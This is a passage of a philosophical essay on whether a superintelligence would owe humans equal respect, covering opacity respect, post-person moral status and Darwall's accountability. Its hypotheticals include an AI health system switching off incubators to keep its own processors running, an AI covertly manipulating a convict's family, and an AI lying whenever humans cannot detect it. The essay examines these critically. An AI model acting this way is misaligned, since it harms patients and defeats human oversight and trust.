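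The system might also go back to the first step and reconsider whether Mara is above the minimum, because the story about her cousin is a poor reason for refusing. If it treats every poor reason as evidence that she is below the minimum, it will accept her decisions only when it agrees with them. Bennett thinks that once we know someone has the threshold capacities, we should, for practical purposes, interpret what she does as the product of at least that much thought and agency. People can still criticise her choice as one made by a competent person, without treating it as a symptom of incompetence.

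### Doctors, teachers and offenders

An obvious objection to opacity respect is that people have to assess each other's capacities constantly. A maths teacher needs to know what her students can't follow, and a doctor treating a stroke patient needs to know how well the patient can plan. Carter reports in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) that the political philosopher Christopher Nathan makes a version of this objection: the account threatens to become absurd because it would rule out many normal assessments that individuals make of one another.

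Carter replies by distinguishing between contexts. On a "state only" account, opacity respect applies to the relations between a state and its citizens, and individuals do not owe it to one another. On a "twofold" account, individuals owe one another opacity about basic agential capacities, and the state owes its citizens opacity about certain non-basic ones as well. If skill at managing money were a non-basic capacity of this kind, for example, a friend could consider how bad you were at it, but the tax office could not. Carter had already distinguished basic equality between individuals from basic equality between the state and each citizen in *Basic Equality and the Site of Egalitarian Justice* (2013).

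It is hard to say where a superintelligence fits into this. The city's health system acts for the state, so the stricter rules would apply to it. A private assistant that helps one woman with her accounts looks more like a friend. But if the same system advised everybody in the country, it might have more influence over them than any government, and it would be odd to let it act on its assessments as freely as a friend can.

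Bennett suggests three replies to the objection without committing to any. People might waive their right to opacity, as they do when they go to a therapist. The requirement might be weaker in some relationships, such as families, where people should support one another without always asking permission. Or the requirement might apply only between the state and its citizens.

The first reply suits medicine best. A stroke patient who agrees to rehabilitation lets the system test his memory and planning and act on the results, since it couldn't help him otherwise. But he agreed to this for the sake of his recovery, so the system would go beyond his consent if it used the same results to decide how seriously to take his complaint about the ward.

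Some philosophers think respect should involve looking more closely at people. *Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution?* contrasts Carter's model with that of Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, who sees equal respect as an act of recognition that singles out the individual. A patient might well prefer a system that knew who she was to one that treated her as opaque. Opacity respect forbids the system to grade the capacities that make her a person and act on the grade, but the system can follow that rule while still listening to her and learning a great deal about her life.

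Bennett mainly applies Carter's idea to criminal justice. He considers a proposal to give offenders compulsory drugs to change their behaviour. To make the proposal as reasonable as he can, he supposes that the courts would use the drugs only on people convicted several times of serious offences and independently judged dangerous by psychologists. He still thinks there should be a strong presumption against it.

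Bennett argues that giving the drugs is wrong because the state would have to act on knowledge that respect puts off limits, namely how one person's capacity for moral self-control compares with another's when both are above the threshold. He doesn't object simply because the treatment is forced, since he accepts that the state may treat someone against his will if he has a deadly infectious disease and the treatment is easy and harmless. A court may investigate what a man did and why, because in doing so it treats the act as his own and asks him to answer for it. It may also condemn him, but it may not look for whatever would make him behave better and then use it on him. Bennett doesn't think this rule is absolute, since respect is not the only value and the harm to victims might sometimes be too great.

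Bennett's argument would also cover interventions much gentler than drugs. Suppose a superintelligence notices that a twice-convicted burglar stays out of trouble in the weeks when his sister rings him. It starts sending her small reminders to ring, without telling either of them why, and the burglaries stop. It has not coerced the man or touched his body, and he may be glad of the calls, but it has treated him as a mechanism that works better with a certain input. Objections based on coercion or bodily integrity would miss this, which is a point in favour of Bennett's account. But burglary victims also have claims, and they might reasonably ask why the system should give up a harmless method that works. In this case, it could easily tell the man what it has noticed and ask whether he would like its help instead.

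### Equality without a shared capacity

Carter and Rawls both assume that we should respect people because of a capacity they have. In *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, the philosopher Richard Dean examines the wider view that respect for some capacity, such as rationality or choice, is the basis of all or much of morality. He grants that the view must have some appeal, since it is so popular. One of his clearest examples is the philosopher Allen Wood, who bases Kantian ethics on the dignity of rational nature.

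Respecting people for a capacity, whether or not they use it, is a strange idea, as Dean's title indicates. We admire people for playing the piano, but hardly for being able to learn it if they never do. Arneson raises a similar doubt with an imaginary mouse. One side of its brain has rational abilities like a human's, but the mouse never uses them because it has a fixed desire to do only what mice do. He isn't sure that these unused abilities would give it the moral status of a human.

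If respect for persons isn't respect for a capacity, a superintelligence couldn't claim more of it by having more capacity. That would remove the ranking that caused the problem, but also the reason Rawls and Carter gave the superintelligence for respecting Mara, so the superintelligence would need another reason.

Williams thinks the reminder that people are all human is more useful than it sounds, because it draws attention to what societies have often ignored in the groups they mistreat. People feel pain, become attached to one another, and suffer when they lose those they love. Mara can grieve for her cousin as deeply as a better reasoner could, and a superintelligence would have reason to take account of her grief even if it had no regard for her intelligence. But a kind owner has the same reason to spare a dog suffering, and it doesn't yet show that Mara's refusal should be final. Williams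 comes closer to showing this when he adds that people want to pursue their own purposes and not be instruments of someone else's will.

According to Galeotti (2018), the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni provisionally assumes that people are moral equals instead of looking for a common property that gives them their worth. He then examines cases in which someone violates that equality and asks what makes the violations wrong. An integral sense of self is central to his argument. A superintelligence that followed this method would ask what it does to people when others treat them as inferiors. It could find good reasons not to humiliate Mara without comparing her abilities with its own. A larger gap in ability would not weaken those reasons, and contempt from so capable a mind might even do her more harm.

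In his doctoral thesis, David Mcbride (2017) argues that political, legal and social equality don't depend on the arguments for the equal moral worth of all humans. He thinks that even the best of those arguments can't be repaired, and that human value is neither equal nor unequal. A superintelligence that agreed with him could support equal votes and equal treatment in court without deciding whether Mara was worth as much as her surgeon.

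The British political theorist Anne Phillips objects to the search for a justification for equality. In *Unconditional Equals* (2021), she argues that when people base equality on a shared human nature, the justification becomes a condition that ends up excluding somebody. Men who declared that everyone was equal by nature went on treating women and enslaved people as exceptions. For Phillips, equality is a commitment we make to ourselves and others, and a claim we make against those who deny it to us.

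This would protect humans from one of the dangers in Rawls's approach, because a superintelligence can't raise the entry requirement for equality to 500 if there is no requirement. But Phillips can't point to a fact about Mara that would oblige a superintelligence to treat her as an equal. The superintelligence would have to commit itself to equality, or be moved by the claims of people who refused to accept a lower place. Women who demanded the vote made such claims against men who had not committed themselves to equality, and they could also march, go on hunger strike and refuse to pay taxes. Humans might have no comparable way to press their claims on a superintelligence.

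## Whether a superior mind would have higher moral standing

A mind so much better than ours might also have higher moral standing, whereas the compatibility claim assumes that superior ability affects only appraisal. Such a mind could then give Mara all the recognition respect she was due and still treat her roughly as a decent farmer treats a sheep. Women who demanded the vote were right to deny that men ranked above them, but humans who denied that a superintelligence ranked above them might be wrong.

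Philosophers have mostly discussed this possibility in connection with drugs and genetic changes that might greatly enhance human abilities, rather than with AI. They call a being with higher moral standing than ordinary people a post-person, and ordinary people mere persons.

Enhanced humans would clearly have some moral standing, since they could suffer and would care what happened to them. A superintelligence might have none, and so might not outrank Mara, because it could outperform every surgeon in the city without feeling or caring about anything. An unfeeling machine has no moral standing if standing requires the ability to feel, but it could perhaps have standing if all that is required is practical reason, meaning the ability to work out what to do and act accordingly. The dispute about post-persons bears on a superintelligence's rank only if the superintelligence has moral standing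 of its own.

### Buchanan's threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that post-persons are possible. On the Kantian view he favours, someone is a person if she can be accountable for reasons, that is, if she can justify her conduct to others and respond to their justifications. Everyone with this capacity has the same moral standing, just as everyone within Rawls's range does. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar quotes Buchanan's view that greater powers of practical reason would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher standing. Buchanan also complains that nobody has described what a second threshold would be like. He accepts that our failure to imagine one doesn't prove it impossible, but he isn't convinced without a description.

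The philosopher David DeGrazia tried to describe beings who might have crossed a threshold into higher moral standing. In his example, set in 2145, genetic modification has produced people who typically learn ten or twelve languages and remember their early childhood clearly. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They so rarely act against their better judgment that they regard doing so as a psychological disorder. They don't despise ordinary people, because they think that would be prejudice, but they disagree about whether their own moral standing is higher.

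DeGrazia argues that anyone who ranks people above animals because people are accountable should accept a second threshold above people. Accountability, he thinks, comes in degrees. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, because we can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. So is a small child whom we expect not to hit other children. We rank the dog below us because it is so much less accountable. Superior beings could say the same about us, since we are such haphazard moral agents by comparison. DeGrazia isn't sure that either ranking is correct. He claims only that they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals.

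Buchanan replied in 2012 that such beings would be more morally admirable than us but would not have higher moral standing. In Darwall's terms, they would deserve more appraisal respect and the same recognition respect, so his reply is in effect a defence of the compatibility claim. He denied that even the cleverest dog is accountable for reasons. He also thought that DeGrazia faced a dilemma. If DeGrazia gives up thresholds among persons, anyone who is more accountable than someone else has higher standing, and Mara's surgeon may outrank her. If he keeps them, he owes an account of where the second one lies. (DeGrazia's own reply to his critics, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), acknowledges that Buchanan was still doubtful.)

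Buchanan seems to be right about the dog. A dog stays off the sofa because it has learned that someone shouts when it doesn't. Nobody can get it to stay off by explaining that the sofa belongs to a flatmate with an allergy. But if Mara's neighbour tells her that he works nights, she can turn her radio down because he needs to sleep. One of DeGrazia's superior beings would do the same thing as Mara, though more reliably, and it might think of it before the neighbour complained.

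The child is a harder case for Buchanan, since a four-year-old can sometimes stop hitting her brother because it hurts him. So the capacity to respond to reasons develops gradually, and any line drawn along the way will be somewhat arbitrary. This shows that the lower threshold is vague, but it gives no reason to think there is another one far above adult humans.

In *The perils of post-persons*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2012) suggests that superior beings might raise the lower threshold instead. He thinks that what we count as practical reasoning depends on what people can typically do. If much more capable beings became typical, they might judge that we fell short of the minimum, as we judge that children do. Beings who lived for 100,000 years might think that we couldn't hold a thought long enough to reason properly, and beings who communicated directly from brain to brain might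 struggle to see our complaints as coherent moral claims.

Something like this could easily happen among artificial minds. Suppose superintelligences settled their disputes by exchanging detailed models of everyone a decision would affect. Mara couldn't take part, and her half-page letter about a hospital closure might look to them like a toddler's "not fair". But she could still tell them what the closure would do to her, and they could explain their reasons in terms she understood, as a good doctor does with a patient. Their practice would exclude her because they had designed it for minds like theirs, so her exclusion wouldn't show that she lacks the capacity to answer for what she does.

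### Agar's argument from the ranks below us

Agar thinks post-persons are possible even if personhood is a threshold. He distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in a being's capacities changes its moral standing. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but very large ones might.

If the minimum of 30 on the invented scale is a strong threshold, Mara, her surgeon and the superintelligence all have equal standing. If it is weak, Mara and the surgeon are equals because the gap between 45 and 70 is moderate, but the superintelligence, at 10,000, may rank above them both. Human equality is consistent with either kind of threshold, so it can't tell us which kind we have. (Carter's opacity respect would forbid the superintelligence to look for further thresholds, but only if it already had a reason to treat Mara as its equal.)

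Agar's example of weak thresholds is a Spanish school that places students in introductory, intermediate or advanced classes according to a test. Two students in the intermediate class may differ quite a lot, but they get the same lessons. A student who is much better than both goes into the advanced class.

Agar argues that there is probably a higher class of beings than us. Many philosophers recognise at least three moral ranks: a rock has no moral importance, a sheep has some, and a person has more. Practical reason also has no obvious upper limit. Agar thinks it is more like mathematics, which nobody could know completely, than like English, which someone could in principle know perfectly because its speakers collectively know only so many words and rules. Since three ranks appear in the small range of minds we know, he thinks there are probably others in the vast range above us. He compares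 this to the argument that there is probably intelligent life on other planets because there is intelligent life on ours, and he thinks his own argument is stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

Three cases are still very few, and they don't lie along one scale. A sheep outranks a rock because it can suffer, not because it reasons better. On the Kantian view, a person outranks a sheep because she can act for reasons. Each step up adds a new capacity. If the pattern continues, a being with a capacity we lack might outrank us, but the pattern gives us no reason to think that a being with much more of our practical reason would.

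Agar could answer that we wouldn't recognise the new capacity. He thinks that nobody can properly describe a form of reasoning she can't perform. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for example, can work through the key steps of the proof. Likewise, anyone who really understood a post-person's reasoning would be a post-person herself, though perhaps a less able one. This is a good answer to Buchanan's demand for a description, but it would be just as good if there were no post-persons. Agar accepts this, which is why he needs the argument from the three ranks.

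In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2022) argues that people who base moral standing on respect for persons' capacities are committed in principle to ranking post-persons higher. This is because they hold that we must respect a being for its sophisticated cognitive capacities, and post-persons would have more sophisticated ones. Terrill compares denying post-persons higher standing to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she didn't know basic arithmetic.

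For the sake of argument, Terrill also grants Buchanan's supporters that there is no standing higher than full moral standing. He concludes that post-persons would have full standing and humans would have only partial standing, like other animals. In his view, the belief that humans have full standing would then turn out to be a convenient fiction.

Terrill defines post-persons as radically enhanced beings with higher standing than ordinary people, and Buchanan asks whether any enhanced being would meet that definition. Terrill recognizes this worry, but says the commitment to higher standing comes from the principles of the respect-based view, not just from his definition. His example of a mathematician doesn't support this. Treating her as innumerate misjudges her abilities, and we can correct that mistake by asking her harder questions and relying on her answers, without giving her a stronger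 right to life than the person who cleans her office.

### Taking a superior being's word for it

If humans can't understand what would make a post-person superior, Agar thinks they should defer to a sincere being that can. He still finds it absurd that 0.999..., with the nines continuing forever, equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He adopts the philosopher Michael Smith's view that moral truths are what people would accept if they were ideally rational and fully informed. A much more intelligent being wouldn't be ideally rational either, but it would be closer than we are.

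One philosopher who replied to Agar doubted that experts can discover moral truths as they do mathematical ones. Smith's evidence is only that people have slowly come to agree on once divisive issues such as slavery, workers' rights and women's rights. The same critic also questioned whether superior beings would be likely to conclude in good faith that they have higher moral standing.

The history of slavery supports these doubts. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes how Aristotle defended it by arguing that some people lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight, and so needed direction from masters who had it. He was wrong, even though he was an exceptionally good reasoner.

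We also have a better reason to trust mathematicians than their intelligence. Other mathematicians, who would enjoy finding a mistake, have checked the proof that 0.999... equals 1. Suppose that during a power shortage the city's health system announced that it outranked its patients, and would therefore switch off the incubators to keep its own processors running. The system would benefit from this conclusion, and no human could check its reasoning. Agar requires only that the superior being be sincere, but people might be unable to tell whether it was. They would have more reason to believe such a verdict if several separately built superintelligences reached it about a kind of being that none of them belonged to.

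Humans also have a conflict of interest. DeGrazia points out that our moral reasoning is prone to self-interested prejudice, and we would rather not believe that something outranks us. Our reluctance to accept that a superior mind would have higher moral standing is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't.

People might have to act before anyone knows whether a superior mind has higher moral standing. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* imagines a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior post-human but doesn't know whether the post-human has higher standing. If it does, saving the human would be wrong, other things being equal. If they have equal standing, she may save either. Saving the post-human is therefore permissible either way, so she should save it.

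That reasoning doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because it assumes that the other being has at least the standing of a human, and a superintelligence might have none. A firefighter who carried a rack of processors out of a burning hospital and left Mara behind might have let a woman die to save equipment. Even if the machine had standing, it might lose much less than she would, for instance if its owners could restore it from a copy.

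### What people could lose

Even if a superintelligence outranked us, it wouldn't follow that it owed us less than people now owe each other. Agar reports an idea of McMahan's that helps to separate these claims. Most people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but McMahan thinks it can be right in a supreme emergency, when very many lives are at stake. Agar's example is sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. McMahan suggests that it would be harder to justify sacrificing a being with higher standing.

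Suppose it is right to sacrifice a human, Mara, only if this saves at least 10,000 people, and right to sacrifice a superintelligence only if this saves at least a million. The superintelligence then has higher standing than Mara, but she is as protected as she was before anyone built it. She does lose something, because in the rare emergency where sacrificing either of them would save enough people, others should sacrifice her.

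Agar thinks that humans would lose far more, because of what he calls supreme opportunities. These are cases in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit rather than prevent a disaster. We don't allow lethal experiments on people, however useful the results would be, but we do allow experiments on monkeys. Post-persons who had developed from humans might find us ideal subjects for research into their diseases. They might also find uses for us that we can't foresee. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that enhanced minds will expand until all matter and energy in the universe support their thinking, and Agar notes that this could include the matter in human brains and bodies.

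In Agar's scenario, the post-persons never treat humans worse than morality allows, so humans would have no legitimate complaint against them, only about the earlier decision to create them. Agar compares this to a famine caused by climate change. Even if officials distributed the remaining food fairly, the people who starved could still blame those who had let the climate change.

His conclusion depends on why it is wrong to experiment on Mara now. One explanation he considers is that she is capable of practical reason. She would still have that capacity after someone built a post-person, so experimenting on her would still be wrong. The other is that she has the highest moral standing of any being involved. She would lose that position once a post-person was involved, and it might then be permissible to sacrifice her.

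Agar prefers the second explanation because in other cases we think that higher beings may use lower ones. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for people. But the first explanation fits these cases equally well, since carrots and monkeys aren't capable of practical reason either (or not to the degree the Kantian view requires). So we can't conclude from these cases that a being loses its protection because others outrank it.

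The second explanation also has a strange consequence. If researchers wanted to test a drug on Mara that would probably kill her but would cure a disease that affects millions of people, the experiment would be wrong. On the second explanation, it could become permissible if the drug would also cure a disease among post-persons on a distant planet, even though nothing about Mara or what the experiment would do to her has changed. It is more natural to say that the experiment is wrong because of what it does to her.

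The philosopher Michael Hauskeller's reply to Agar supports this. Hauskeller thinks that talk of moral standing is mostly shorthand for differences in capacities that seem morally relevant to us. We say that a rock has no standing because we can't hurt or kill it. If he is right, Mara's standing is a summary of facts about her, such as that she can suffer and make plans, and the mere existence of a superintelligence can't change those facts. Hauskeller doesn't see enough reason to expect radically enhanced people to have higher standing than the rest of us. He also denies that it would be wrong to create them if they did.

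### Whether anything could make up for the loss

If Agar were right, humans would suffer what Douglas (2012) calls a meta-harm in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*. It would be permissible to harm them in more situations, which would itself be a harm, in addition to any injuries they suffered. Agar doubts that humans would get enough in return. People use monkeys in research on Parkinson's disease, but nobody would treat a sick monkey before a human patient with the resulting therapy. Similarly, post-persons might share the benefits of their inventions with us only after meeting all their own needs.

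Douglas thinks Agar has chosen the wrong comparison, because humans often mistreat monkeys and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. To predict how humans would fare, we should ask how monkeys would fare if people treated them only in morally justified ways. If morality required people to compensate the monkeys fully for any harm, for instance, the monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without people.

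Douglas also argues that uncompensated harm to humans might not make it wrong to create post-persons. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add people to a world with only animals. The people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should leave them out. Post-persons might have even better lives. If they were enhanced from ordinary people, they would also benefit because sacrificing them would be harder to justify.

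The philosopher Ingmar Persson (2013) similarly objects in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* that harm to humans from post-persons would not be bad overall if the benefits to post-persons outweighed it. Agar answered that justice gives priority to the worst off, as Rawls held, and that ordinary humans would probably be the worst off in a mixed society.

In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) also accepts that ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm, but suggests that the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse. Even if the overall distribution may be no worse, Mara is worse off if she becomes a permissible subject for lethal experiments while a superintelligence gains extra protection.

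Douglas suggested to Agar the more reassuring possibility that the difference in standing is real but so small that it would matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar doubts this. The steps from rocks to sheep and from sheep to people make a big difference to what we may do, and he expects the next step to do the same, just as an advanced Spanish class differs a lot from an intermediate one. But a school teaches its advanced students differently because they can learn different things, and it doesn't take lessons away from the intermediate class when it opens an advanced one.

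Humans might also lose their say in politics without losing their protection against injury. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes the common view that adults are entitled to set up political institutions too complex for children and to exclude children from voting. Much more capable beings might likewise claim a right to replace our institutions with ones we couldn't follow.

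Terrill tries to reassure people who worry about losing their immunity by arguing that beings with better moral capacities would be more likely to do what they should, and might even generously decide that humans should survive in some emergencies. He also proposes strengthening protections now for beings with partial standing, which would help animals and might one day help us. One of the principles he draws on comes from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, and it forbids killing or hurting sentient beings unless beings with stronger standing have no other feasible way to achieve their goals. This would rule out a great deal of cruelty, but it would permit a superintelligence to kill Mara if its project really required it.

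Sparrow thinks the more important question is what superior beings would do. Humans abuse animals that are plainly able to suffer, and exploit apes that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. He suggests that a society marks out its higher class partly by leaving some beings open to mistreatment. A superintelligence might not share these habits, since it wouldn't have our evolutionary history. But an argument that it owed humans full respect would protect them only if the superintelligence acted on it.

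### Schwitzgebel's three routes

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might come to matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that gives us moral standing. It might have a capacity that we lack and can't imagine. Or there might be no clear answer to how many persons it is.

The quantitative argument applies to more than intelligence. If pleasure and pain matter most, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than any human might deserve much more moral weight. If flourishing matters most, a being with far richer friendships and creative work might. But Schwitzgebel notes that we don't rank humans this way. People with intense emotional highs and lows don't deserve more consideration than calm people, and more productive people don't deserve more than less productive ones. Full moral standing plausibly requires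 only being "good enough", as on Rawls's view, so a superhuman being might just be our equal.

The qualitative route fits Agar's three ranks better than his own emphasis on practical reason does, because each rank came with something new. Schwitzgebel compares us with a sea turtle, which can feel pain but could never understand cryptocurrency. Perhaps some further capacity, which he calls Z, is to our ability to follow moral norms as that ability is to a turtle's sentience. Someone who thinks moral standing has only one basis can reject this, but if it has several, there is no clear reason to suppose that humans have them all. So Z is possible, but a superintelligence wouldn't have higher standing just because it was very good at what humans already do.

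The third route applies especially to AI. Artificial persons might copy themselves, merge, overlap or keep backups. Suppose the health system were a person that split into a hundred copies every morning to see patients and merged at night. In a vote on how to spend the city's money, it could claim one vote or a hundred. With a hundred, it could outvote Mara's whole street without any copy having higher standing than hers. It would also have an incentive to split before every vote. Schwitzgebel thinks there might be no determinate answer to how many persons such a being is, and that we might have to count it differently for different purposes.

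The quantitative route also allows a being to deserve more weight in practice while having the same formal standing as everyone else, as in DeGrazia's preferred theory. He tentatively suggests that we abandon ranks and say that all sentient beings have equal moral standing because they all have interests. In one of his examples, four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat, and all will drown unless one goes overboard. We should sacrifice the dog because the people would lose more by dying, not because they outrank it. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes the theory as holding that some beings are owed more than others because they have more or stronger interests.

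DeGrazia sees an advantage in this theory because humans would not have lower standing than post-persons. But if a superintelligence could have pleasures we can't imagine, or plans that would take thousands of years to complete, it might lose far more by being switched off than Mara would by dying. It would then be right to put Mara overboard, even though they had equal standing. Sparrow is puzzled that anyone finds interest-based theories comforting, since they make it easier to justify treating humans as humans now treat animals.

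The compatibility claim therefore requires both equal standing and limits on what others may do to a person for the sake of someone with stronger interests. Kant's ban on using people merely as means is one such limit. If it protects Mara, a superintelligence may not take her organs to finish its project, even if the project is worth more than her life.

### What superintelligent machines would owe humans

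Most arguments about post-persons concern beings descended from humans. Some philosophers doubt that humans and an artificial person would have the same reasons to respect each other as humans do among themselves, because its nature might be so different that the two could not live together peacefully in the same place. For example, all humans have reason to accept a rule against killing because any of them could die, but a machine with copies in five countries has much less to gain from the rule.

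Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, ask what superintelligent machines would owe humans and what humans would owe them. Higher standing bears most directly on what humans would owe the machines. If a superintelligence had it, people might have to rescue it first, or make greater sacrifices for it than for each other. What the machine owed Mara would depend on what she was like and on whether it could act on moral reasons. It might even have duties to her without having any moral standing itself, if it could follow such reasons but nothing could be good or bad for it. (A Kantian would reject this, since on that view the ability to act on moral reasons is what gives a being its standing.)

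Livingston and Risse mention a reading of Kant's basic moral principle as a test of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Lying fails the test because nobody would believe anyone if everyone lied freely. The test works without ranking the liar and the person who hears the lie. If every superior mind lied to humans whenever it thought this useful, humans would stop believing them, and the lies would no longer work. The health system would therefore have a reason not to lie to Mara about the risks of her operation, whether or not it outranked her. But a superintelligence might say that its principle was to lie only when humans couldn't find out. Humans would then go on believing it and have no occasion to object.

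## Whether humans could hold a superior mind to account

If a superintelligence lied to people, they would have grounds to complain even if they could never find out. The standing to complain is central to Darwall's later account of respect, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He argued that to respect a person, you must not only recognize that she is one but also acknowledge her authority to make demands of you and to hold you to account if you ignore them. On this view, a superintelligence could treat someone faultlessly and still not respect her, because it didn't think it had to answer to her.

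### A foot on your foot

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. The first is to get him to see that you are in pain and feel sorry for you. He would then have the same reason to end your pain as anyone else who could, though he is best placed to do it. You wouldn't need to speak, since a grimace might be enough.

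Alternatively, you could tell him to get off. You would then be claiming the authority to demand it, and if he accepts that authority, he also accepts that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls the man's reason for moving "second-personal" because it depends on one person's authority to make a demand of another.

Darwall also imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet. This man may think that the rule against doing so outweighs everything else, but he denies that he is accountable to anyone for following it, even God. Darwall argues that the man doesn't respect people as persons, because he doesn't accept that anyone has a right to have him keep off their feet. He treats the rule rather like a rule of logic. We ought not to contradict ourselves, but a stranger who does so hasn't wronged us, and we usually have no standing to demand that he stop.

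A superintelligence could easily resemble this man. Suppose the city's health system rigidly follows fixed rules against misleading patients and operating on them without consent. That might be enough for recognition respect as Darwall defined it in 1977. Now suppose the system gives Mara the wrong figure for a risk, and she complains. It corrects the figure because its rules require accuracy, but it doesn't think it owes her an apology or that she has anything to forgive.

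On Darwall's later account, the system has missed that a person with a right has several powers that other people lack. He explains in an essay for Grazer Philosophische Studien (2014) that only she can forgive someone for violating the right, and that others may wrong her again if they seek an apology for her against her will. She can often waive the right too. If Mara told the system that she would rather not hear about the risks, it would not wrong her by keeping quiet.

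### Why a demand might presuppose equality

The man standing on your foot could accept that you have some authority over him but think that he has more. Darwall tries to rule this out by asking what you assume when you make a demand.

If you only wanted the foot gone, you could push it. When you demand that he move, you expect him to do it because he accepts that you are entitled to demand it. You therefore assume he can see this for himself, at least once you point it out, since it makes no sense to hold someone responsible for ignoring reasons he couldn't appreciate. Advice doesn't require this assumption. A man may have a good reason to take his medicine even if he will never understand that reason, and his doctor can ask him to trust her.

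You also assume that the man can make the same demand of himself and act on it. Darwall calls this ability second-personal competence. He concludes that you must share with the man the authority to hold him responsible, because you can both hold yourselves and each other to account.

Darwall thinks that even a superior's authority to give orders depends on a more basic authority that she shares with the people under her. A sergeant can order a private to do ten push-ups, and he can't order her to do any. But if he disobeys and she blames him, she implies that he should be able to see that he is to blame. If she also warns him that she will put him in detention, she has to assume that her warning differs from the same threat made by someone with no right to carry it out, which would wrong him. Darwall infers that any genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it in a way that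 is consistent with their equal basic authority.

A superintelligence could therefore hold a high office, such as running the health service, without having greater basic authority than the patients. Knowing more wouldn't by itself give it authority over them either. Joseph Raz thinks an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A superintelligence might pass that test in much of medicine, but Darwall denies that superior knowledge is enough. If the system knows which pills would help Mara, she has good reason to take its advice. She would be foolish to ignore it, but she wouldn't wrong the system.

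### Fichte's summons

Darwall develops this argument from an idea of the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who published the first part of his *Foundations of Natural Right* in 1796. Fichte asked how someone becomes aware of herself as a free agent. When she acts alone, she thinks about the things she is acting on, such as a door she wants to open or a path she might take. If she tries to observe herself acting, she only becomes another object she is observing.

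Fichte thought that another free being must summon a person, calling on her to act by her own decision. A summons doesn't make her act the way a shove makes her move. To understand it, she has to think of herself as able to decide how to respond, and of the other being as free too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, Fichte thought she must then grant the other the same sphere of freedom as herself, but only if the other reciprocates.

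This condition would let a superintelligence avoid being held to account. Fichte held that people freely choose whether to live in community with others, and that someone who refuses does them no injury but must leave human society altogether. A superintelligence might refuse, and people could hardly ask it to leave if it ran their hospitals.

Darwall therefore departs from Fichte here, and says that Fichte might not have agreed with him. He argues that two beings can't bind themselves by an agreement unless each already has the authority to do so. When they recognise each other, they acknowledge a standing that both had beforehand. If this is right, Mara doesn't depend on the superintelligence to give her authority, and it can't remove her authority by declining to deal with her. (The argument also doesn't need Fichte's theory of how people become self-conscious, which might not apply to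 machines.)

### Carter's objection

Ian Carter, who proposed opacity respect, objects that the presupposition of equal authority may be false. If people's authority comes from their capacities, and those capacities are unequal, their authority might be unequal too. Someone might have as much authority as her equals, more than her inferiors and less than her superiors.

Demands would still make sense in such a world. A father who tells his five-year-old daughter to stop pulling the cat's tail assumes she can understand him and stop herself, but not that she has as much authority as he does. A superintelligence could likewise tell Mara not to bring visitors with flu onto the ward and expect her to hold herself to this, while thinking that her demands on it counted for much less.

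Darwall needs to show both that people assume this authority and that it is real. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains that on his view a demand gives someone a reason only if certain conditions are met, and that people who make demands suppose they have the authority to bind others. But they could be wrong. Someone who prays assumes there is a god to hear her, but that doesn't show there is one. One reviewer of Darwall's book also doubts that we are bound to respect others just because we presuppose their standing when we deal with them.

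The best reply to Carter is that making a claim on someone takes very little ability. To demand that a man get off your foot, you need to understand that the foot is yours, that he is standing on it, and that people may not stand on each other's feet. To accept the same demand from him, you need to understand that the rule protects his feet too. Someone who speaks twelve languages understands these things no better than you do and has no greater right to keep people off her feet.

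Intelligence helps people argue for their claims. A good lawyer can make a much better case than her client could, and may notice that he is owed money he didn't know about. But the claim still belongs to the client, and he can drop it against her advice. A superintelligence would likewise be better than Mara at arguing about what anyone owed her, but her claims would still belong to her.

A five-year-old has less authority than her father because she can't yet reliably hold herself to demands. She wouldn't lose any more authority if her father became twice as clever. Second-personal competence is therefore a threshold, like Rawls's, but it better explains why differences above the threshold don't matter, since a simple claim doesn't require extra intelligence.

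The remaining inequality might even favour humans. If we can't hold people responsible for ignoring reasons they are unable to appreciate, a superintelligence could demand of Mara only what she could understand. It would be accountable for more than she was, because it could understand anything she managed to put into words.

A more serious weakness of Darwall's argument is that it applies only to beings that make demands, and the more capable a mind is, the less often it needs to make them. Suppose the health system wants its clinics to be full. It could require patients to cancel a day in advance and blame those who don't. It could instead predict who won't turn up and book a second patient into the same slot. It would then be asking nothing of anyone, and it would no more presuppose that Mara has authority than a farmer who puts up a fence presupposes that his sheep do. Darwall could still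 say that it fails to respect her, but not that it contradicts itself.

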